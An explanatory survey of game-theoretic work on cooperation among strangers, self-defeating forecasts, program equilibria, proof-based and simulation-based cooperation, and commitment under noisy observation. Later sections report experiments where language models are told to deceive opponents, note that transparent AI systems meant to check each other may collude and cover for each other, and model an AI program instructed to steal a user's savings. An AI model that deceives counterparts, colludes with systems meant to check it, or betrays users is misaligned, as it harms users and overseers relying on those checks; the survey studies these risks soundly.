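Strangers rarely know each other's full history. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a large population whose members meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before playing, each player sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions toward others. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + *g* and the cooperator gets −*l*. Defecting therefore gains a player *g* if the partner cooperates and *l* if the partner defects. A small fraction of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of payoff.

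Earlier theories showed how cooperation could survive among strangers if everybody was rational, but most of those arrangements collapse when even that small fraction of people is not. Whether another arrangement can replace them depends on whether *g* or *l* is larger.

If *g* is larger than *l*, full cooperation cannot last, however many past acts people see. Defecting is then more tempting against someone who will probably cooperate than against someone who will probably defect, so a player with a clean record is more likely to be exploited than one with a bad record. As a result, a player who always defects gets better treatment than one who sometimes cooperates.

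If *l* is larger than *g*, cooperation can last as long as people see at least two of a partner's past acts. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample contains no defections and defects against one whose sample contains two or more. After seeing a single defection, people defect only some of the time, just often enough that the immediate gain from defecting equals the later loss from a damaged reputation. If people see only one past act, *g* must also be no greater than 1, because a habitual defector would otherwise gain enough from partners who forgive defection to do better than everyone else. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, even where cooperation can last.

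In the version of the game with cost *c* and benefit *b*, *g* and *l* both equal *c*/(*b* − *c*), so this version is exactly on the border between the two cases.

Heller and Mohlin then consider players who learn only whether a partner's earlier interactions ended in conflict, not who was to blame. This information supports full cooperation when *g* < (*l* + 1)/2, provided that players see at least two interactions. With *g* = 0.4 and *l* = 0.2, for example, cooperation fails if players see the partner's own acts but can survive if they see only whether a conflict occurred.

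The limit comes from the way conflicts spread. Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff by *g*, and retaliation by a later partner lowers it by 1 + *l*. To deter defection, later partners must retaliate with a probability of at least *g*/(1 + *l*). Each defection leaves a conflict on two records, the defector's and the victim's, so if the required probability is above one half, each conflict leads on average to more than one new conflict, and cooperation breaks down. The limit is no higher when people can see what both players did. They would then recognise that somebody who defected against a defector had probably been retaliating, but they would also expect that person to defect again.

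Players can sustain cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma if they see how a partner treated people who cooperated, but not how the partner treated people who defected. They can then punish a defector without hurting their own reputation, whereas cheating a cooperator can always hurt it.

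## When must prediction fail, and can two agents predict each other?

A prediction is harder to get right if the subject learns it before acting, and harder still if the subject is also trying to predict the predictor. A restaurant's guests can avoid the first problem by keeping their expectations to themselves.

### Agents that defy the prediction

Suppose a predictor must announce either "one box" or "both boxes", and the subject hears the announcement and does the opposite. Either announcement will be false, even if the predictor knows exactly how the subject will react, so better data or more skill can't help.

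Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a subject can falsify a prediction without hearing it announced. His subject wants to falsify any prediction, knows what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied that the subject would take one box, the subject would realise this and take both. The information therefore either implies nothing about the choice or is partly false. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, however much anyone knows about the person. Even so, a subject with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions, so if one predictor expects one box and another expects both, one of them is right.

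Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the subject and the predictor both have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to follow the subject's reasoning, which includes a copy of the predictor's own, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to, and perhaps they can never both finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, and if only the subject finishes, the predictor has to guess. For any predictor there may be a subject it can't predict, and for any subject there may be a predictor that can predict it, but Scriven had not shown that any subject could escape every predictor.

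A predictor can also prevent defiance by hiding its prediction. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests sealing the prediction in an envelope, or encrypting it and withholding the key until the subject has acted. Newcomb's predictor similarly puts its prediction into a closed box.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

A forecaster who has to publish may still succeed by giving a percentage. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates the forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that some price forecasts can remain accurate after publication, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts.

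Suppose that if a pollster forecasts a vote share of *x* for a candidate, the candidate gets 0.9 − 0.6*x*, because supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. The forecast is correct if

*x* = 0.9 − 0.6*x*, so 1.6*x* = 0.9 and *x* = 0.5625.

If the pollster publishes 56.25 percent, that is what the candidate gets.

Some forecast matches the outcome it leads to whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Let *R*(*x*) be the outcome that follows a forecast of *x*, with both between 0 and 1. Since *R*(0) is at least 0 and *R*(1) is at most 1, continuity guarantees that *R*(*x*) = *x* for some *x* from 0 to 1.

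Scriven thought that a contrary subject could falsify statistical forecasts too. If told that it will choose an option *r* percent of the time, the subject can choose that option 100 − *r* percent of the time. But this reaction is continuous, and the forecast is right at *r* = 50. The subject can falsify every forecast only if its reaction is discontinuous. For example, it could always take one box when the forecast probability of its doing so is below 50 percent, and never take one box otherwise.

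Even when a correct forecast exists, the pollster still has to find it. If the same electorate voted repeatedly, the pollster could publish each result as the next forecast. Starting from 50 percent, the results would be 60, 54, 57.6 and so on, and each error would be 60 percent of the one before. With Scriven's reaction, however, a forecast of 90 percent would lead to 10 percent, then 90 again, and the pollster would never reach the correct forecast of 50. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning models that engineers keep retraining on fresh data. The process settles down if changes in the model don't change the data too much.

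To get the forecast right the first time, the pollster has to know how voters will react, including how many will believe it. Suppose half the voters ignore the forecast, and 60 percent of those voters support the candidate. The overall vote share is then 0.75 − 0.3*x*, and the correct forecast is 57.7 percent. If the pollster assumed everyone was listening and published 56.25 percent, the candidate would get 58.1 percent. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers these demands so stringent that nobody may ever find the correct forecast, even if it exists.

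Palacio-Vera's own model allows people to revise their expectations after each error. Some people, called "hermits", do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. Others, called "trackers", do the same, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everybody is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecast.

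Continuity may also fail in markets. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can deal with jumps by randomising. Suppose the forecaster announces 49 or 51 percent with equal probability to the subject who one-boxes exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. The subject then one-boxes half the time, so a tester who treats the two figures as practically the same finds the forecasts accurate. The forecasts fail if the tester separates the two figures, because the subject always one-boxes after hearing 49 percent and never after hearing 51. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find randomised forecasts that pass a chosen collection of tests,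 however abruptly people react.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in what people do. Suppose people follow any definite forecast but toss a coin if told "50 percent". A forecast of 50 percent is then perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone guess what a particular person will do, while a forecast of 100 percent would always come true.

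### Tossing a coin against a predictor

Subjects can randomise too. Scriven pointed out that a subject who chooses among *n* options with equal probability limits the predictor to a success rate of 1/*n*. If the subject takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor knows this but can't foresee the random event, its best possible accuracy is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

Without a special rule, randomising would be profitable in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone more likely than not to take only that box. A subject who takes only that box with probability 0.51 then always finds the million and takes the extra $1,000 on 49 percent of occasions, for an average of $1,000,490. Under Nozick's rule, the box stays empty for anyone the predictor expects to randomise, so the average falls to $490. The predictor only has to foresee that the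 subject will randomise, not what the outcome will be. If it does so with probability *d*, the subject loses an average of $1,000,000 × *d* and gains only $490 compared with always taking one box, so a detection rate of one in 2,000 is enough to make randomising unprofitable.

### Two programs that run each other

Two agents may each try to predict the other, as when two programs that can read each other's source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each program simulates the other and copies its move, the first runs the second, which begins by running the first, and so on forever, so neither ever chooses a move.

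The simplest solution avoids simulation. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that compares the other player's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits any other program gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. But the test is fragile, because adding a blank line to one program makes both defect.

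In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. With a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, they create a chain of simulations that each run has probability ε of ending, so the chain contains 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.05 the average is 20, and fewer than one chain in 100 exceeds 100 runs. The innermost run cooperates and each outer run copies the one inside it, so both programs always cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this with a repeated game, in which the innermost run is the first round and each outer run responds to the round before.

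A player might try to cheat by submitting a program that defects on 1 percent of its runs. Each defection against a cooperator scores 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. But Oesterheld's program simulates the cheat's program separately, and 1 percent of those simulations also end in defection. Oesterheld's program then defects too, which usually lowers the cheat's score by 3. It runs the simulation only with probability 1 − ε, so cheating brings no gain as long as 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3.

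Each player needs the other's code, enough computing time to run it, and a trial run that the other program can't distinguish from the real game. The method is also harder to use with more players. With three players who use separate random numbers, each run starts two more, and at ε = 0.05 only about 5 percent of the simulations would ever end. The players could avoid this by sharing a list of random numbers, so that every branch stops at the same depth.

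### Cooperation by proof

A program can look for a proof of what another program will do instead of running that program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach. Its basic program, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

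A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 lets two FairBots avoid the naive simulators' regress, even though each cooperates only if it proves that the other does. The theorem applies to formal theories that can prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic. If such a theory proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*", it also proves *S*. Here, *S* is the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

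1. Suppose that *S* is provable.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, because *S* includes that.
3. Each therefore cooperates, so *S* is true.
4. This argument is itself a proof, within the theory, of "if *S* is provable, then *S*".
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves *S*, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a limited version of FairBot called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot checks proofs of up to *k* symbols and cooperates with its own copy if *k* is large enough. If its theory proves only true statements, it never cooperates with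 a defector. The table compares DupocBot, with a large enough *k*, with the other two programs.

| Program | Against its own copy | Against the same rule in different code | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |
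| DupocBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

The two players can cooperate even if they choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that Oesterheld's program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. A more cautious proof-based program also checks that its partner would punish an unconditional defector with a high enough probability. If it requires 99 percent and ε is 0.05, it defects against Oesterheld's program, which punishes a defector only 95 percent of the time.

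Proof-based prediction can fail even between two simple programs with unlimited time. CupodBot, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two moves swapped throughout its code. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two play each other. Their formal theory treats the names of the moves symmetrically, so swapping the names turns any proof into another of the same length. DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contradicting what they had proved. Both searches must then fail, whatever the limit, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot gets 0 because it cooperates when it finds no proof of defection.

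A proof-based program needs the other program's exact code, a theory that proves only true statements, and enough time to find the proof. The code must also be simple enough to reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Running the network is much easier, which favours Oesterheld's simulation-based method.

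### When the code is only partly visible

Duclaux and colleagues also model programs that receive only a belief about which program they are facing. One version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent and the belief assigns 90 percent to a conditional cooperator and 10 percent to a defector, it cooperates. A defector that looks exactly like the conditional cooperator can then exploit it.

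Partial information about a program is provably useless if each player can always replace their program with one that makes a different move but gives the other player the same evidence. Equilibria in definite programs then have the same outcomes as the game's ordinary equilibria, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs has this weakness, because the program can behave differently on any input that wasn't tested.

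In Duclaux and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where the more successful programs spread. The researchers don't consider this desirable in every setting. If two AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, cooperation between them may mean covering for each other, so the designer may want to limit what each can learn about the other.

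### Reflective oracles

If a program could always predict what any program will do, it could predict its own output and then do the opposite, a contradiction like the liar's paradox. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this with a hypothetical device, called an oracle, that programs can query about the probability of a program's output. Given a program and a probability p, the oracle returns yes if the program's chance of outputting 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

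A program can query an oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. The oracle can avoid the contradiction by answering yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold at which the oracle may answer randomly. This is the same solution as the 50 percent forecast for Scriven's contrary subject, and the paper proves that some oracle can handle all such questions at once.

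With this oracle, two players can each know the odds of the other's actions and choose a best response to them, which is by definition a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they therefore predict each other perfectly and both defect, because neither makes its cooperation depend on the other's. The two players also have to consult the same oracle. For example, if both want to drive on the same side of the road, one oracle may predict that everybody drives on the left and another that everybody drives on the right.

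No ordinary computer can be such an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which builds on the idea, calls its results "purely theoretical", though it shows that computers can approximate the strategies it considers.

### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Players who can't read each other's code have to learn from each other's moves. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly, update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule, and always play a best response to those beliefs. They proved that if each player initially gives the other's true strategy some positive probability, their forecasts become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. As with Fudenberg and Levine's doubtful observers, a player's forecasts can be badly wrong only a limited number of times.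 But the forecasts become accurate only about what happens in the game, so a player may stay wrong forever about how the other would react to a move it never tries.

It is hard to ensure that each player's beliefs give weight to the other's true strategy. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, which must allow for the other player's best response to its own beliefs, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls finding beliefs that meet this requirement for every player the grain of truth problem.

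Suppose each player thinks the other follows one of ten simple patterns. The best response is to watch for all ten and adapt. If that strategy isn't one of the ten, each player has ruled out what the other is really doing. In 1997 the economist John Nachbar proved that this problem arises in many repeated games. If the strategies that players consider are varied enough and similar for both sides, the players can't learn to predict all those strategies and also have best responses among them.

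Reflective oracles offer one way around this problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* constructs a class of strategies that use such an oracle, and the class includes the best responses to beliefs about it. But players who simply maximise expected reward may still play badly, because they may never try the move that would correct a mistaken belief. Players who experiment in a suitable way converge to an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The 2025 paper gives strategies that converge even when the players don't know what game they are in, and strategies that a computer can approximate by revising its answers indefinitely. It also describes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which a subject would need in order to forecast itself.

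Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, are more pessimistic about prediction between perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs. For example, two players might each show one side of a coin, with the first winning if the sides match and the second winning if they differ. If the first expects heads with probability 51 percent, its only rational choice is to show heads. If the second foresees this, it shows tails for certain, so the 51 percent forecast was far off. The players can be both rational and correct only if their forecasts make each of them exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and when the payoffs are uncertain, they don't know exactly what those forecasts would be.

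Foster and Young show that in some games no learning rule lets perfectly rational players predict each other accurately. A player who tries to predict its opponent changes its own behaviour, the opponent notices and changes too, and the forecasts remain substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time. This result is compatible with convergence to an *approximate* equilibrium, because a player who is almost indifferent can mix heads and tails at a very small loss, which a perfectly rational player wouldn't accept.

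### Starting from perfect prediction

Another line of work assumes that players predict each other perfectly and asks what they would then do. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy introduced the idea in 2000. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) explains that perfect prediction requires every prediction to be correct, and also that if a player had chosen differently, the others would have predicted that choice.

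The theory looks for outcomes that would still occur if everybody anticipated them. In Parfit's desert, suppose the driver gains if the agent pays after the ride, loses if it keeps the money, and gets nothing by driving on. Rescue followed by non-payment can't be the outcome, because the driver would have foreseen it and driven on. The remaining outcomes are no rescue and rescue followed by payment. The driver prefers the second, so the driver stops and the agent pays, whereas a causal reasoner would keep the money. In 2018 Fourny and colleagues proved that this kind of reasoning works in games where players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between outcomes. They called the resulting outcome the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

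*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) traces the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to what each side assumes about the prediction. Two-boxers assume that the prediction is correct but would have been the same, and therefore wrong, if they had chosen differently. One-boxers assume that it would have been correct either way. On this account, both choices are rational given their assumptions.

Foster and Young's result is a reason not to assume perfect prediction, since rational players can't always learn to predict perfectly. The assumption is easier to defend when the predictor can run the subject's code or see its intentions in some other way.

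### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now study program games by experiment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code. They gave the models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They also removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and in the hardest version replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

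| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Every model was told to reason step by step except o4-mini, which reasons before answering by default. Disguising the names had little effect, which suggests that the better models didn't just recognise famous strategies. They did worse on strategies that use randomness. The scores are overall accuracies, and *J* can't be calculated without separate hit rates for cooperative and uncooperative strategies. The task is also easier than predicting a program whose move depends on the predictor's own code.

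In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 played each other by submitting programs. A match had ten stages, and in each stage the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of a game about collecting coins on a grid. Before writing its next program, each copy could read the program its opponent had just used. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

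All three types generally scored best against the models told not to deceive. The other two types exploited those models only moderately, and the models trying to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first stage. The models still reacted to their opponents' code, since a language model acting as judge classified only 9.9 percent of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. The models mostly adapted by rewriting their programs between stages, rather than writing programs that analysed the opponent's code during play.

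In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. This makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium, because over ten rounds players can reward and punish each other without reading any code. Tennenholtz's and Oesterheld's programs, by contrast, work even if the game is played once. Tit-for-tat is also common in the text that models learn from.

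Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the non-deceivers or the deceivers could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the models told only to maximise their score always took over. The models could see each other's code in both games, so visible code alone did not ensure that the non-deceivers survived.

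## Will a self-interested counterparty look, and act on what it sees?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must examine every subject and act on every prediction. A lender or an employer can instead decide whether an examination is worth the expense and what to do about the result. In game theorists' models of these decisions, even a very accurate predictor may respond to the subject's choice much less than its accuracy would allow.

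### Paying to look

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before moving. They assume that the simulation reveals the other player's exact move, that the other player can't react to being simulated, and that the simulator then makes its best response. They point out that writers on Newcomb's problem generally treat the predictor's behaviour as fixed, whereas their simulator chooses to simulate only when it expects a net gain.

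Their main example is a trust game. Alice may let an AI program manage her savings, but the company that supplies the program may have instructed it to steal them. In the simplified version below, Bob supplies the program and a simulation costs Alice 2. Her payoff is listed first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts him without looking | 20, 20 | −20, 40 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
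| Alice simulates, then trusts or walks away | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

If Alice couldn't simulate, Bob would do best to defect whenever she trusted him, so she would walk away and both would get nothing.

Simulation doesn't make Bob completely reliable. If he always cooperated, Alice would trust him blindly to save the 2, and he could then get 40 by defecting. If he defected often, she would simulate every time, and defecting would earn him nothing. In equilibrium, each randomises with probabilities that make the other's two options equally good. Let *d* be the probability that Bob defects. Alice earns 20(1 − *d*) − 20*d* = 20 − 40*d* by trusting blindly and 20(1 − *d*) − 2 = 18 − 20*d* by simulating. These are equal at *d* = 0.1. If Alice simulates with probability *s* and otherwise trusts blindly, Bob earns 20 by cooperating and 40(1 − *s*) by defecting. These are equal at *s* = 0.5. Alice then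 earns 16 on average and Bob earns 20.

Simulating saves Alice 20 whenever Bob would have defected, so it is worth 20*d* to her. She is willing to leave the decision to chance only if 20*d* equals the cost of simulating, *c*, so *d* = *c*/20.

| Cost of simulating | Bob defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 50% | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 16 | 20 |
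| 0.2 | 1% | 50% | 19.6 | 20 |

As the cost of simulation falls, Bob defects less, but Alice simulates just as often, because her rate depends only on how tempted Bob is to defect. If defecting brought him 80, she would have to simulate 75 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium jumps, a small change in cost doesn't change the simulator's strategy and shifts the other player's in proportion. As long as simulating has any cost, some defection has to remain, because otherwise Alice would have no reason to simulate.

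Bob earns 20 at every simulation cost in the table, so once the cost is below 10, the point at which Alice would stop simulating, he gains nothing by lowering it further. He could end defection altogether only by paying Alice more than the simulation costs her, so that she always simulated. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to simulate carelessly and keep part of the money.

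Simulation that lowers Alice's payoff by only 2 doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If she is at least 90 percent sure that Bob will defect, a simulation has at most a one in ten chance of revealing that he will cooperate, which would be worth 20 to her. Her expected gain is at most 2, so she walks away without simulating him, and Bob has no reason to cooperate.

In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice always trusts Bob when he cooperates and trusts him half the time when he defects. Her simulation is perfect, with a *J* of 1, but the informativeness of her behaviour is only 0.5, exactly the level at which Bob is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

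### Where simulation helps and where it harms

The trust game belongs to a larger class in which simulation helps both sides. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one where, if the simulated player could openly commit to a definite move, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium. They prove that simulation always creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every ordinary one, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and that the simulator's choice between equally good moves doesn't affect the other player.

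In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. For example, suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100, and the second pays the first if the numbers match. The second player relies on being unpredictable, so they want simulation to be as difficult as possible.

Simulation can also harm the player who uses it. In the next game, the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

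| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always prefers Left, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2. If the simulator is going to simulate the column player, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the simulator will respond with Up. The column player's payoff then rises from 1 to 2, and the simulator's falls from 2 to 1. With free simulation, both outcomes are equilibria, so the simulator might prefer to be unable to simulate.

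Easy simulation leaves both players worse off if their cooperation depends on a secret. In one of the paper's examples, two partners could start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner would protect the money with a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, but would almost certainly fail and go to prison, so the money is safe and they start the business. But if the first partner can easily simulate the second's choice of password, the second foresees the theft and refuses to start the business.

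In some games, both players do best when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. Such a game is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and to the other player if it always does, and either can refuse to play. There is probably no simple rule for telling all these cases apart, because Kovařík and colleagues show that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without simulation.

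### Programs that toss their own coins

So far, Alice has learned exactly what Bob's program will do. In a later paper, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the program uses random numbers she can't foresee, so simulating it tells her only the probability of each action.

In the game above, this destroys the cooperative equilibrium. Once Alice has simulated Bob's program, she has lost 2 whatever she does next, so she will trust any program that cooperates at least half the time (the paper assumes she breaks ties in Bob's favour). Bob can therefore replace a program that always cooperates with one that cooperates exactly half the time. If Alice trusts it, he averages 30 instead of 20. But Alice then averages 0 from trusting, and loses 2 on average if she simulates first. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and without simulation she walks away.

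Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds can't help in any game where the program sees Alice's move before acting. Learning them can help if Alice has a safer way to trust Bob and the program can't tell which one she has chosen. Their example has larger losses.

| | Bob's program cooperates | Bob's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
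| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice could only trust fully or walk away, Bob could let his program's cooperation rate fall to 83.3 percent. When she can also trust partially, she does so if the rate is below 88.2 percent. Bob wants full trust, so he keeps the rate at 88.2 percent, where either kind of trust gives Alice an average of about 5.9. In equilibrium, Bob usually submits the program with this rate but sometimes submits one that always defects, and Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. If simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 2, Bob submits the program that always defects 8 percent of the time and Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time. Alice then averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

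Unpredictable randomness can even help when secrecy matters. If the second business partner picks the password at random, simulating that partner reveals only that every password is equally likely, so the business can go ahead.

Leaders in other games can also have reason to randomise, as Bob does in the trust game. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, consider games where the follower can see the odds of each action the leader might take. They prove that, in games without certain kinds of ties, a leader who can do better than in every ordinary equilibrium must commit to a random mixture.

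The best mixture often lies exactly where the follower's response changes, which is risky if the follower has to estimate the odds. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives an example in which the leader's advantage disappears when the follower has seen only a limited number of past moves. Suppose Alice tests Bob's program ten times in the first trust game and trusts it if it cooperates at least five times. A program that cooperates half the time has a 38 percent chance of failing and earns Bob about 18.7. One that cooperates 70 percent of the time rarely fails and earns him about 24.8, and trusting it is worth 8 to Alice. But if she were sure that Bob would submit the 70 percent program, she would skip the tests.

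### Why a confident follower ignores the signal

The same difficulty arises when observation is free but slightly unreliable. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a leader who moves first and a follower who sees an imperfect signal of the leader's move. He illustrated his result with a small game, in which the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
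|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower plays, the leader gets 1 more by playing C, and the follower always gets 1 more by matching the leader. If the follower sees nothing, both play C and each get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader can play S and get 5, because the follower will match it.

For the leader, this is Newcomb's problem with different payoffs. Subtracting 3 from each of the leader's payoffs leaves 2 and 0 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. Playing S corresponds to one-boxing, the follower playing S corresponds to a full box, the prize *M* is 2 and the sure amount *K* is 1. Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, Bagwell's leader acts before the follower gets the signal, so even a causal reasoner can count the effect of its choice on the signal. For a causal reasoner in Newcomb's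 problem, the results apply to a policy it can fix before the predictor looks.

Suppose the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. Its *J* is 0.8, well above *K*/*M* = 0.5. If the follower always did what the signal suggested, the leader would average 4.8 from S and only 4.2 from C. But a follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat the signal "C" as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S.

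The only equilibrium in which both players make definite choices is therefore the one without commitment, where both play C and the follower ignores the signal. Making the signal more accurate doesn't help. Even if it is wrong only once in a million times, a follower who is certain of the leader's move will assume that any signal to the contrary is an error. With a perfect signal it can't assume that, so a follower who expected S but sees C has to change its mind. *Game Theory Explorer* (Savani and von Stengel, 2014) shows that even the game with a perfect signal has an equilibrium in which the follower always plays C. Game theorists usually dismiss it because the follower would be acting against its own interest if it ever saw the leader play S. That objection no longer applies if the signal is even slightly noisy, because the follower can then treat a signal of S as an error.

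### Leaders who keep the follower guessing

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's claim depends on considering only strategies without randomization. They showed that his game also has an equilibrium in randomized strategies whose outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when the noise is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that in almost all games, with any number of players, at least one equilibrium outcome under a perfect signal remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the signal is slightly noisy.

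A follower who is unsure what the leader has played can use the signal. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to S before seeing the signal. With 10 percent noise, it should act on the signal "C" only if 0.1*q* < 0.9(1 − *q*), that is, *q* < 0.9, and on the signal "S" only if *q* > 0.1. If the leader plays S exactly 90 percent of the time, the follower is indifferent after the signal "C" and can randomise.

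In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) computes the equilibria of this game for different levels of noise. With 10 percent noise, the game has three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after "S" | Follower plays S after "C" | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
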